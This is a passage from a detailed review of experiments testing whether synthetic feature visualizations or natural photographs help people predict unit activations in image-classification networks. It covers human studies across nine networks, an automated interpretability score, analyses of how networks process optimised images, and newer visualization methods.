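*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports a much higher score from the covering task, which it used to compare methods of making synthetic images. Its 42 participants were right in 87% of the trials for nine inner units of ResNet50 when they saw images made with the 2017 approach. However, the paper reports no results for people without references. Given the 83% in the pilot, it would be a mistake to credit the images with most of that score.

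*Feature Accentuation* (2024) made the choice harder without covering anything. Its participants saw a piece of a photograph. The piece strongly excited a unit in InceptionV1's layer mixed4e, but the rest of the layer responded to it differently than to the unit's top photograph. Participants then chose between two new pieces. Both were about equally similar to the first piece, as measured by the layer's activations, but only one excited the unit.

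Over 50 units, people scored 50.3% with no explanation, 55.9% with the unit's top photograph, and 58.4% with an image made by activation maximisation that started from the first piece instead of from noise. The standard errors are about five points, so these differences are uncertain, and the experiment did not include ordinary feature visualizations. But photographs again helped only a little when the wrong option closely resembled the right one.

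Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two options with a task in which participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they thought a feature was present. The researchers scored each click from 0 to 100 against a heatmap of where the feature responds, with chance at 50. The median scores for six vision transformers ranged from 71 to 86, so people can often locate what a feature responds to. These participants had more help than those in 2021, because they saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and a heatmap for each photograph together. The features also came from sparse autoencoders, which should make them less polysemantic than single units. Since everyone saw the same combination, the scores don't measure how much the synthetic image contributed. Someone who always clicked on the main object might also have scored above 50.

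## Do the findings hold for other networks and for less extreme images?

Up to 2021, the evidence that photographs help people more than synthetic images came from one network, InceptionV1, and from query photographs at the very ends of each unit's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the 2020 task with nine networks and made the query photographs less extreme for two of them. Photographs helped more than synthetic images in every network they tested with both. With slightly less extreme query photographs, people who saw synthetic images did little better than guessing.

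### Nine networks

The team chose networks that differ in size, design, training data and resistance to adversarial examples:

| Network | Main difference |
|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | Oldest and smallest, with 6.8 million weights |
| ResNet-50 | A common later design with 50 layers |
| WideResNet-50 | More channels per layer |
| DenseNet-201 | Many more layers |
| ConvNeXt-B | A recent convolutional network with 89 million weights |
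| ViT-B/32 | A vision transformer |
| CLIP ResNet-50 and CLIP ViT-B/32 | Training on 400 million captioned images instead of about a million from ImageNet |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Training against adversarial examples |

There were reasons to expect the larger networks to be easier to understand. A network with more units has less need to store unrelated features in the same unit. Earlier work had also found that networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people use too.

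Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk did the 2020 task with nine reference images per side. For each network, the team picked 84 units at random, choosing a layer first and then a unit within it, so that the layers with the most units would not dominate the sample. For each kind of reference image, 63 people judged 40 units each, giving 30 answers per unit. The team chose these numbers to detect a difference of ten percentage points between two networks, the smallest difference they considered relevant in practice.

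They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and about 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks. They rejected people who failed more than one of five very easy trials, finished in under 135 seconds, or almost always clicked on the same side. About 10,600 responses failed only because the person had already taken part. The checks removed over 40% of the data, but they didn't depend on whether people answered the main trials correctly, so they shouldn't favour either kind of image. The team published all the responses, including the rejected ones, as a dataset called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI).

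### Making comparable synthetic images

Olah's group had tuned the 2017 recipe for InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the best number of steps and the best weight for the diversity term varied between networks, and sometimes between two units in the same layer. Fixed settings would have favoured some networks, so the team chose them separately for each unit:

1. Run at least 2,500 steps, and stop when the gradient no longer shrinks.
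2. Make images without the diversity term, and check that they excite the unit more than any photograph in the dataset.
3. Add the diversity term with a weight of 1, then 10, then 100 and so on, until the images excite the unit less than the best photograph does.
4. Search between the last weight that worked and the first that failed, halving the interval six times, and keep the largest weight that works.

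For every network, the synthetic images therefore excited their units at least as strongly as the best photograph did, and were about as varied as they could be while still doing so.

This is a reasonable way to treat networks equally, but it may not produce the clearest images. The procedure matches images by activation, not by how well people understand them, and a strong diversity term can add unrelated details. But unclear images can't explain the whole advantage of photographs, because photographs had also done better than images made with the original settings for InceptionV1.

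The two vision transformers had no synthetic condition. Ordinary activation maximisation gave incoherent images for them. Other researchers had published a method that gave recognisable images, but one of its steps adds large-scale noise to the image. When Zimmermann's team reduced or removed that noise, the images became unintelligible. They concluded that the method was in effect searching at random, and did not use it.

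### Photographs did better in all seven networks

With photographs, people were right in about 80% of trials, whichever network the units came from. Scores were lower with synthetic images in all seven networks for which the team made them, with averages between roughly 55% and 75%. The main comparison included 588 units from these seven networks, up from 105 in the 2020 experiments, so an unlucky selection of units is no longer a plausible explanation for the result.

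Adversarial training made the synthetic images more helpful. During this training, an algorithm alters each photograph slightly so that the network misclassifies it, and the network learns to classify the altered version correctly. Once the network has learned to ignore adversarial patterns, the optimisation should have fewer ways to raise a unit's activation without producing a recognisable image.

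People did significantly better with synthetic images from the robust ResNet-50 than with those from the ordinary one. They also did better with them than with synthetic images from any other network except InceptionV1. Sensitivity to adversarial patterns is therefore probably one reason why people struggle with synthetic images. But even for the robust network, photographs were still far more helpful.

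For photographs, confident answers were more often correct than hesitant ones in almost all networks, but for synthetic images this was true in at most two. Researchers should therefore not put much trust in their own confidence about what a feature visualization shows.

A unit that people find easy to understand from photographs is not always easy to understand from synthetic images. A unit's two scores were clearly correlated in some networks but not in others. The team also looked for properties that might make a unit easy to understand from photographs, such as responding to only a few images or in only a small area of the image, but neither of these predicted the scores.

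### Newer networks were no easier to understand

None of the eight other networks led to higher scores than InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old at the time. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers scored lower. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant, so there is better evidence that scale didn't help than that it did harm.

The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%. Accuracy was unrelated to how well people understood a network's units from photographs, but with synthetic images people tended to do worse on more accurate networks. This may be due to the method rather than the networks, since the team adjusted two settings for each unit but otherwise used a procedure that other researchers had developed on InceptionV1.

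Comparisons between networks also depend on how often people can answer by ruling out the wrong photograph. In a control experiment, Colin and colleagues put the baseline for this strategy at 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, instead of 50%. ResNet-50 scored higher in the 2023 study (83%, against 80% for ViT-B/32), but ViT-B/32 was further above its new baseline, by about 26 points compared with about 23 for ResNet-50.

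However, simple subtraction ignores the fact that a network with a higher baseline has less room for improvement. The usual correction for guessing, $(p-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, takes this into account. With the new baselines as $\gamma$, it gives

$$\frac{0.83-0.60}{1-0.60} \approx 0.58 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.80-0.536}{1-0.536} \approx 0.57$$

for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 respectively, which is practically a tie. These corrections shouldn't be taken too literally, but they show that small differences in the raw scores are not a sound basis for ranking networks.

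### Less extreme photographs

In the main experiment, the query photographs ranked just below the 180 images that activated the unit most strongly, or just above the 180 that activated it most weakly, in ImageNet's training set of about 1.28 million. The team then repeated the task for ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 with less extreme queries. They took the strongly activating photograph from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the weakly activating one from the other end of the range. The reference images were as extreme as before.

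A photograph at the 99th percentile is less extreme than it may sound, because about 12,800 training photographs excite the unit more strongly. At the 95th percentile the number is about 64,000, and at the 85th about 192,000.

Scores dropped sharply at the 99th percentile. With synthetic images they fell close to 50%, so the team didn't test these images at the harder levels. With photographs, scores for almost every unit fell further as the queries became less extreme. People's scores on a unit in the easy version poorly predicted how much they would drop. By mistake, only 63 of the 80 units were the same at all levels, but the results for those 63 were similar.

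The harder task could be unfair if a unit's strongest responses have a different cause from its moderate ones. For example, if a unit responds very strongly to cats and moderately to cars, the reference images would show only cats, while a query from the 95th percentile might show a car. In that case, one would expect the distribution of activations to have a second peak at the top of the range. Zimmermann and colleagues found a single peak with a smooth tail, and took this as evidence that the harder queries show the same kind of behaviour as the references.

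That check is not very strong. They plotted 15 units of InceptionV1, whereas the harder tasks used two other networks. A unit's responses to cats and cars could also overlap enough to form a single smooth curve. The researchers who studied curve detectors had to sort photographs by hand to find out what caused moderate activations. So the sharp drop may occur partly because some units respond to different things at different strengths.

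This is still a problem for anyone who wants to explain a unit. A unit that responds to cars at the 95th percentile does so for tens of thousands of photographs, and neither kind of reference image would reveal it. The proof that a unit's extremes don't determine its behaviour in between did not establish how often people are misled about trained networks in practice. In these two networks, even the best photographs were a much poorer guide to the top 1% of responses than to the top 0.02%.

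People may still be able to understand moderate responses. The team always chose reference images from the extremes, so we don't know how well people would do with references from the 99th or 95th percentile. This would be easy to test with photographs but harder with activation maximisation, which is designed to produce extreme responses. When Borowski's team stopped it early, they could see hardly anything meaningful in the images.

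### A score that needs no participants

Testing every unit of InceptionV1 with people would cost about $25,000, by the team's estimate. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with a program. It performs the same task, with nine strongly activating references $E^+$, nine weakly activating references $E^-$ and two query images $q^+$ and $q^-$, and works as follows:

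1. **Measure similarity.** Compare each query with each reference using DreamSim, a measure of how alike two images look. DreamSim turns each image into a list of numbers with the help of several vision networks, and takes the cosine similarity $f$ of the two lists. Its makers had adjusted it to match people's judgements of similarity.
2. **Average over the references.** For a query $q$ and a set of references $E$, calculate $s(q,E) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{e \in E} f(q,e)$.
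3. **Compare the two sides.** Calculate how much more a query resembles the strongly activating references than the weakly activating ones: $\Delta(q) = s(q,E^+) - s(q,E^-)$.
4. **Turn the difference into a probability.** The program should choose correctly if $\Delta(q^+)$ is larger than $\Delta(q^-)$. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the size of that lead into a number between 0 and 1:

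$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \alpha = 0.16$$

5. **Average over tasks.** Repeat this for 20 sets of images. The average of $p$ is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

Suppose $q^+$ has an average similarity of 0.50 to the strongly activating references and 0.20 to the others, so $\Delta(q^+) = 0.30$. The averages for $q^-$ are 0.25 and 0.35, so $\Delta(q^-) = -0.10$. The lead is 0.40, and $\sigma(0.40/0.16) = \sigma(2.5) \approx 0.92$.

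The published formula multiplies by $\alpha$ instead of dividing by it, and so does an earlier workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). This must be a notation mistake. A cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the lead can't exceed 4, and multiplying it by 0.16 would limit the score to $\sigma(0.64) \approx 0.65$. But the paper reports average scores of 0.99 for some groups of units. With division, a lead of about 0.74 is enough to give a score of 0.99.

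Zimmermann and colleagues fitted only one number, $\alpha$, to people's answers, using 5% of the units in the IMI dataset. This leaves little room for overfitting.

### How well the score matches people

Averaged over units, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.98 with people's scores across 14 conditions. These conditions cover nine networks, two of which were also tested with harder query images. Any sensible measure should give lower scores for the harder images, so the correlation slightly overstates how well the program matches people.

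For individual units, the correlation was 0.80. The team's simulations put the maximum possible at 0.82, because 30 answers per unit give only a rough estimate of how easy the unit is. Two older similarity measures reached only about 0.5 and 0.7 for individual units, although they matched DreamSim in comparing whole networks.

The best evidence for the score comes from predictions made in advance. In both InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, the team selected the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, leaving out units that people had already judged. The highest scores averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the lowest averaged 0.63 in InceptionV1 and 0.59 in ResNet-50. The 236 people who then did the task performed best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with the randomly chosen units from 2023 in between. The correlation between score and human performance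 was 0.85 for the newly tested units.

The program only measures which pictures look alike and has no information about what a unit computes, yet it predicts very well which units people will find easy. People may be doing the task in much the same way. A high score would then mean that a unit's most activating photographs look alike and differ from its least activating ones. That is useful to know, but it falls short of understanding the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that developers could optimise networks for the score without making them any more understandable.

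### 835 networks

Using the program, the team tested all the units of 835 networks, more than 70 million units. This took roughly 1,000 hours on graphics processors, and the team estimates that the same survey with people would have cost over a billion dollars. All the reference images were natural exemplars, so the survey measured how well photographs explain units but didn't compare them with synthetic images.

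Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 scored highest. The best units scored about equally well in most networks. The networks differed mainly in how many of their units scored near 0.5, and the photographs were almost useless for those units.

More accurate networks tended to have lower interpretability scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. InceptionV1 classifies 69% of ImageNet photographs correctly and scores 0.908, while one of the most accurate networks classifies 88% correctly and scores 0.864, only 0.044 lower. The 2023 study had found no such relationship for photographs, but it covered only nine networks and could easily have missed one.

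With query images from the 2nd and 98th percentiles, average scores fell to roughly 0.8 or below. This suggests that the difficulty people had with less extreme photographs isn't limited to the two networks they were tested on.

Units in wider layers and in later layers tended to score higher. When the team averaged convolutional and linear layers in large groups, the scores had a correlation of 0.94 with width and 0.85 with depth. For individual layers the correlations are only about 0.26 and 0.38, so neither width nor depth predicts a given layer's score well.

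The team also followed one ResNet-50 through training. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training photographs, then declined as accuracy improved. They suspect that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones. The score was above chance (0.5) even before training, apparently because many units of an untrained network respond to colour, which people can match easily.

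An appendix tests the program on synthetic reference images with its settings unchanged. The program's average scores for each network had a correlation of 0.95 with those of people who had seen synthetic images. The program therefore seems able to compare how well synthetic images explain different networks, but this check covers only the few networks that people had judged. The appendix doesn't report how well the program predicts people's scores for individual units with synthetic images.

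### Comparisons from 2026

In the clicking task described earlier, people see synthetic images and photographs together. Newer evaluations that use this task can therefore compare networks, but they cannot compare synthetic images with photographs.

Colin and colleagues found that a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs was easier to understand than four similarly sized foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Its median score was 86, compared with medians of 71 to 80 for the foundation models.

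In a separate task, people described each feature in their own words. Descriptions from different people agreed most for the same model, and a program that compares text with images also scored them as matching the images better than the descriptions for the foundation models did. People felt most confident about DINOv2, which learned from photographs without labels, although it had the lowest scores for both clicking and agreement.

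Performance on other tasks did not predict how understandable a model was. With only six models, this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, but it does not support the idea that more capable models are easier to understand. Models were easier to understand if their features responded to small, distinct areas, and if they grouped things into broad categories as people do.

Training can also change how understandable a model is. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, used the clicking task to compare DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had trained further on people's judgements of which images look alike. The median score, based on 119 participants across three models, rose from 71.2 to 86.8. The adjusted model's features responded to smaller areas and looked simpler. But the model's accuracy in classifying ImageNet photographs fell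 from 84% to 77%.

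## Do networks process the synthetic images as they process photographs?

A synthetic image and a photograph can excite the same unit for different reasons. If they do, the synthetic image would be a poor guide to how the network processes photographs, even for someone who interpreted it perfectly. Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this possibility in *Don't trust your eyes*, without human participants. Three of the five researchers had also worked on the experiments with people. In most layers of InceptionV1, the activations for photographs of a class were no more similar to the activations for that class's synthetic images than to the activations for photographs of unrelated classes. The same paper contains the proof that a unit's extremes guarantee very little about the rest of its behaviour.

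### Comparing activations layer by layer

Photographs of cats have paws, whiskers and fur in common, so they should activate some of the same units as the network processes them. If the synthetic image for the "cat" class shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate those units too. Geirhos and colleagues chose class units for this test because it is clear what each one should respond to.

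The researchers picked ten classes at random and made ten synthetic images for each with the 2017 method. They ran these images through InceptionV1, along with photographs from ImageNet's validation set that the network classified correctly, and compared the activations for pairs of images at each of 138 layers and sublayers. They used a sample because comparing all the photographs of all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years.

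Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the activations for each image from highest to lowest and compares the ranks. Without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of activations and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of activation $i$. Suppose a photograph produces the activations 9, 6, 4, 2 and 1, and a synthetic image produces 90, 40, 60, 20 and 10. Only the second and third have swapped ranks, so the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. The synthetic image's much stronger activations don't lower the correlation, because only their order counts.

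The team then put the average correlations for each layer on a common scale:

$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{synthetic}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{synthetic}}$ compares synthetic images with photographs of the same class, $\rho_{\text{same}}$ compares photographs of the same class with each other, and $\rho_{\text{different}}$ compares photographs of different classes. If these were 0.31, 0.40 and 0.30, the score would be 0.1. The score is 1 if the synthetic images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 if the synthetic images resemble them only as much as photographs of other classes do.

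The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

### What a score near 0 means

Geirhos and colleagues accept that the early layers will process synthetic images somewhat differently from photographs, because synthetic images have strange colours and textures. They object to the difference in the middle layers, where earlier work had described units that respond to parts of objects. A good synthetic image of a cat should activate the units for cat parts, whatever its colours. The higher similarity scores near the end of the network are weaker evidence of similar processing than they seem, because the optimisation directly rewards a high class score and the last layers are closest to that score.

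The comparison is too weak to support Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion that feature visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images. Photographs of cats and airplanes have a lot in common simply because they are photographs. For example, most have one main object near the middle and a plainer background. A synthetic image lacks much of this, which lowers its correlation with every photograph. If it also contains cat features, which raise its correlation with cat photographs, the two effects could cancel out and leave a score of 0.

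The layout of the images probably matters too. The team compared activations position by position, so the largest layer contributed 802,816 numbers per image. A synthetic image with pieces of cat all over it activates the channels that a photograph of a cat would, but at many positions where the photograph would not.

Comparing the synthetic cat images with airplane photographs as well would help to settle this, but the team's three comparisons don't include that one. If the synthetic images resembled cat photographs more than airplane photographs, they would contain something specific to cats, even with a score of 0. The team's result is good evidence that the network as a whole responds to synthetic images very differently from photographs, but weaker evidence that the synthetic images show the wrong features.

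The team points out that a high score would not prove that an image is faithful either. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would score highly but mislead viewers about what the unit responds to.

The test covered ten class units in one network, whereas the experiments with people used channels inside the network. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the difference in processing could explain why photographs helped people more. This is plausible, but they did not check whether people do better on units whose synthetic images produce activations more like those produced by photographs.

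### Are the images just unusual?

A reviewer asked whether the low scores arise simply because synthetic images are unlike anything in the training data. To check, the team calculated new baselines from two other collections of photographs, ImageNet-V2 and NINCO. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard classifiers are roughly 10 to 15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes.

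Photographs of the same class in these collections were still far more similar to each other than synthetic images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. If unfamiliarity were enough to disrupt the processing, these photographs should no longer resemble each other much. The team concludes that a simple shift away from the training data can't explain the low scores, unless the shift is much larger for synthetic images than for NINCO.

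That exception is a serious possibility, because NINCO still consists of photographs. The new baselines also compare unfamiliar photographs only with each other. A closer parallel would be comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats. If drawings also scored near 0, the test would mostly measure style, since people easily recognize a cat in a drawing.

### Optimised images with natural activations

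The closest thing to a published reply is *Feature Accentuation*, which accepts the criticism and tries to meet it. Its researchers repeated the comparison, using ordinary correlation instead of ranks, and conventional feature visualizations again did badly. Their own method starts from a photograph $x_0$ and penalises changes to the activations in one layer:

$$x^* = \underset{x}{\arg\max}\;\big[\,a(x) - \lambda\,\lVert f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x_0)\rVert\,\big]$$

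Here $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit and $f_\ell(x)$ is the list of all activations in layer $\ell$. The penalty worked best in the early layers. Without it, the images drifted towards ordinary feature visualizations. With a very strong penalty, the activations in early layers stayed natural, but those in later layers were less like the activations for other photographs of the class.

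With a moderate penalty, the images, which the researchers call "supernatural images", resembled photographs of the class more than those photographs resembled each other. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each cat photograph's activations are the sum of a part common to all cats and an equally strong part peculiar to that photograph. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, while an image that produces only the common part has a correlation of $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ with each of them. By the same reasoning, leaving out the backgrounds of individual photographs should raise an image's score, so missing backgrounds can't explain why ordinary feature visualizations score so low.

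The method partly favours the good result, since the images start as photographs and the penalty rewards natural activations. But the researchers also compared the images with other photographs of the class, so the result isn't entirely circular. It shows that optimisation can raise a class score without making the network's other activations unnatural. An image with natural activations can still be a misleading explanation, though. When the researchers made a photograph of an iguana more like a school bus, the new image suggested that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana, although the photograph had lowered the "school bus" score. They also note that an image may have to differ from photographs to reveal that a network relies on something irrelevant. Supporters of feature visualization had claimed the same advantage for optimisation.

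*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes a different kind of test. Researchers added sparse marks to a white canvas until an image encoder, a network that turns images into lists of numbers, produced an output very similar to its output for a target photograph. They then gradually blended the marked canvas into a real photograph of the target. Similarity often dropped sharply partway through, then recovered. The researchers infer that the encoder can reach the same output by two separate routes, one for sparse marks and one for natural images. The evidence is indirect, because they blended pixels and did not compare activations in each layer, and a half-and-half blend is itself an unusual image.

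### Units that never respond to a photograph

Some units, which Geirhos and colleagues call silent units, output zero for every photograph in the training set. In the first version of their paper, from June 2023, they reported that silent units made up 2.28% to 4.36% of all units in three ResNets, but that InceptionV1 had almost none. Activation maximisation still produces ordinary-looking images for silent units, so a viewer cannot tell from the image that the unit plays no part in classifying the training photographs.

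The team traced many silent units to batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel after the convolution. If $z$ is the channel's value measured in standard deviations from its average, the unit's output is

$$\max(0,\; \gamma z + \beta)$$

where the network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ during training. A unit falls silent if $\gamma$ is tiny, $\beta$ is strongly negative, or both. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\beta = -1$, for example, $z$ would have to exceed 10 before the unit responded at all. No photograph may ever come close to that, whereas activation maximisation can push a unit far beyond its natural range. InceptionV1 predates batch normalisation, which may be why it has so few silent units.

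Silent units, which have an activation of zero on every photograph, are rare. They are easy to find, because the zeros show up in any search for the photographs that most excite a unit. The final version of the paper leaves out the counts of silent units. Though rare, they clearly illustrate a more general problem, that a synthetic image shows what excites a unit but not what the network uses the unit for.

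Neuroscientists distinguish between a cell's receptive field, which concerns the input that drives it, and its projective field, which concerns its effects on other cells. Feature visualization deals only with the first. Suppose a class score depends on the units $h_k$ of the layer below:

$$S_c(x) = \sum_k v_{ck}\, h_k(x)$$

The synthetic image for unit $k$ maximises $h_k(x)$, which doesn't depend on the outgoing weights $v_{ck}$. If the unit responds to fur, its image is the same whether $v_{ck}$ is positive (fur counts as evidence for class $c$), negative (fur counts against it) or zero. Changing all the outgoing weights could therefore change the network's decisions without changing the image.

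A unit's synthetic image doesn't show where the unit's output goes. For example, one InceptionV1 unit detects only cars, but its output goes mainly to dog units. This problem doesn't affect class units in the same way, because their output is the network's classification.

### What the extremes can guarantee

The path comparison concerns one method and one network. The theorems in *Don't trust your eyes* apply to any method that shows a viewer only the most and least exciting images, even if it finds them perfectly. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that turns an image with $d$ pixel values, each between 0 and 1, into an activation between 0 and 1. The viewer receives

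$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\; x_{\max},\; f_{\min},\; f_{\max})$$

that is, one image for each extreme together with its activation. A decoder $D$ is any rule for turning this information into predictions for all other images. It could be a formula or a person's judgement. The error is the largest gap between prediction and truth over all possible images, written $\lVert f - D(\Phi(f)) \rVert_\infty$.

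The first theorem rules out any guarantee better than that of always guessing the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. For every decoder and every neural network $f$, there is another network $f'$ with exactly the same extremes, $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$, for which

$$\lVert f' - D(\Phi(f')) \rVert_\infty \;\geq\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The midpoint rule uses only the activations of the two images, so seeing the images themselves doesn't improve the guarantee. The second theorem shows that it's impossible even to guess reliably which extreme is closer, unless the unit's output never changes.

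The proof needs only two simple functions. Let $x$ be the amount of fur in an image, from 0 to 1, and consider the units

$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\, 2x-1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_2(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-2x)$$

| Amount of fur | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The viewer sees the same two images for both units, one without fur and one full of it, with activations of 0 and 1. Both units also reach one of their extremes at other amounts of fur, but the viewer sees only one image per extreme. At a moderate amount of fur, $x = 0.5$, the first unit's activation is 0 and the second's is 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A small network can compute either function, so knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network doesn't help the viewer tell which one it computes.

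### Which restrictions help

More can be guaranteed if the viewer already knows something about the unit:

| What the viewer knows about the unit | What the extremes guarantee |
|---|---|
| It is part of a neural network | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It consists of linear pieces | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It never falls as pixel values rise | Nothing better than the midpoint |
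| It is convex (it curves upwards, like a bowl) | The error can still reach a quarter of the range |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit $L$ | Something, but only if $L$ is small |
| It is linear, with several inputs | Not enough in general |
| It is linear, with one input | Exact predictions |
| It is constant | Exact predictions |

The limit on the slope, known as a Lipschitz constant, is the most interesting case for real networks. In the fur example, both functions have a maximum slope of 2, so knowing that $L = 2$ doesn't rule out either. If $L = 1.5$, the activation at $x = 0.5$ must lie between 0.25 and 0.75. At $x = 0.25$ it can't exceed 0.375, so the viewer knows the activation there is closer to the minimum. If $L = 1$, the function has to be a straight line.

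Geirhos and colleagues mention earlier work that links smaller Lipschitz constants to greater resistance to adversarial examples. This fits the finding that people did better with synthetic images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than from the ordinary version. But the theorems don't predict the size of that benefit, and a real network's Lipschitz constant may be far too large for any useful guarantee.

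The team also tested whether linearity is related to how well people understand a unit. They used 84 InceptionV1 units for which they had people's scores with synthetic images. Starting from 20 strongly activating photographs per unit, they ran 512 steps of activation maximisation and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. A linear unit's gradient never changes direction. Units whose gradients turned less at the very start tended to have higher scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and score. The correlation weakened when they included later steps. A second measure, how far the search strayed from a straight line, had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). The researchers rightly call this evidence preliminary, because they tried several measures and only one showed an effect.

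### Guarantees and everyday success

The theorems are consistent with the experiments in which people predicted activations from synthetic images better than chance, because a rule can work for some units and fail for others with the same extremes. The researchers compare this to the "no free lunch" principle, by which success on some functions is offset by failure on others. A viewer cannot know in advance which kind of unit they are looking at. The researchers consider it an open question whether training on real photographs mostly produces units that suit human intuition.

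This is also the question that matters most in practice. The theorems cover trained networks, but the proof allows training data chosen so that the awkward function is correct. The theorems also measure the worst error over all possible images, most of which look like noise, so a viewer could correctly predict a unit's response to every photograph and still fail.

The theorems also give no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images. In an arbitrary network, a unit's activations for nine photographs, or for 50,000, don't determine its response to the next one. The case for photographs therefore rests on the experiments with people.

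Geirhos and colleagues consider feature visualization a useful tool for analysing what a network represents, and hope that their criticism will lead to better methods, as similar criticism did for saliency maps. Until then, they recommend using the images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always together with other methods, such as looking at photographs from the dataset. They also show that people can build networks whose visualizations do not reflect how the networks behave, and advise outside auditors, such as regulators, not to rely on the images.

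They suggest that future work either give up activation maximisation or design networks whose structure makes the images more reliable. Görgün and colleagues took the first approach in 2025 with VITAL, which optimises an image so that its activations in the network are distributed like those of real photographs.

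## Have later methods made the synthetic images more informative?

Newer methods produce more natural-looking images, and in one 2023 experiment people predicted a network's responses better with such images than with images from the 2017 method. But none of the three methods described here has been compared with photographs in a prediction task, so nobody knows whether they would close the gap found in 2020.

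| Method | What keeps the image natural | What people did in the evaluation | Photographs as a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO (2023) | The frequencies of an average photograph | Predicted which covered copy a class unit responds to more | No |
| VITAL (2025) | The activations that photographs produce | Rated and described images, and did the covering task | No |
| EnergyDPS (2026) | An image generator | Rated how clear the images were | No |

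A synthetic image can look natural without being informative. For example, a program that ignored the unit and returned a random photograph would get a perfect score for realism, but its output wouldn't explain anything about the unit.

### Moving the waves without strengthening them

Fel and colleagues noticed that when the 2017 method is applied to a vision transformer, the images contain far more fine detail than photographs do. They didn't see this with older networks such as VGG. The method only slows the growth of fine detail, and they suspect that in deeper networks this noise eventually builds up anyway.

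Their method, MACO (short for "magnitude constrained optimization"), makes that impossible. Every wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. MACO sets the magnitudes $r$ to their averages over a collection of photographs and optimises only the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^* = \underset{\varphi}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_t\Big[a\big(t(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|\,\big]$$

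Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse transform, which recombines them, and $t$ is a random transformation. A sharp edge appears where the crests of many waves line up. With random phases, the same waves produce an image that looks like clouds. Fel and colleagues optimised the phases because research on perception suggests that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

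This halves the number of variables and leaves no penalty to tune. MACO also needs only two transformations, adding a little noise and zooming in on a random part of the image that covers about a quarter of it on average. The drawback is that all images have the same strength at any given frequency. If a unit responds to fine stripes, its image can't contain more energy at the stripes' frequency than the average photograph does. The team acknowledges that this could hide some of what a network relies on.

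Fel and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the activations that two sets of images produce in a network; lower is better. For a vision transformer called FlexiViT, the FID between synthetic images and photographs was 231 with MACO and 250 with the 2017 method. For a ResNet, it was 313 with MACO and 318 with the 2017 method. These gains are modest, but the difference was much larger when the team showed the images for the ResNet's classes to six other classifiers, which recognised the intended class in 82% to 97% of the MACO images and 20% to 64% of those made with the 2017 method.

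Removing the cropping and the noise from MACO increased activation but made the images less realistic. For FlexiViT, the class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, while the FID, which is higher for less realistic images, rose from 208 to 325.

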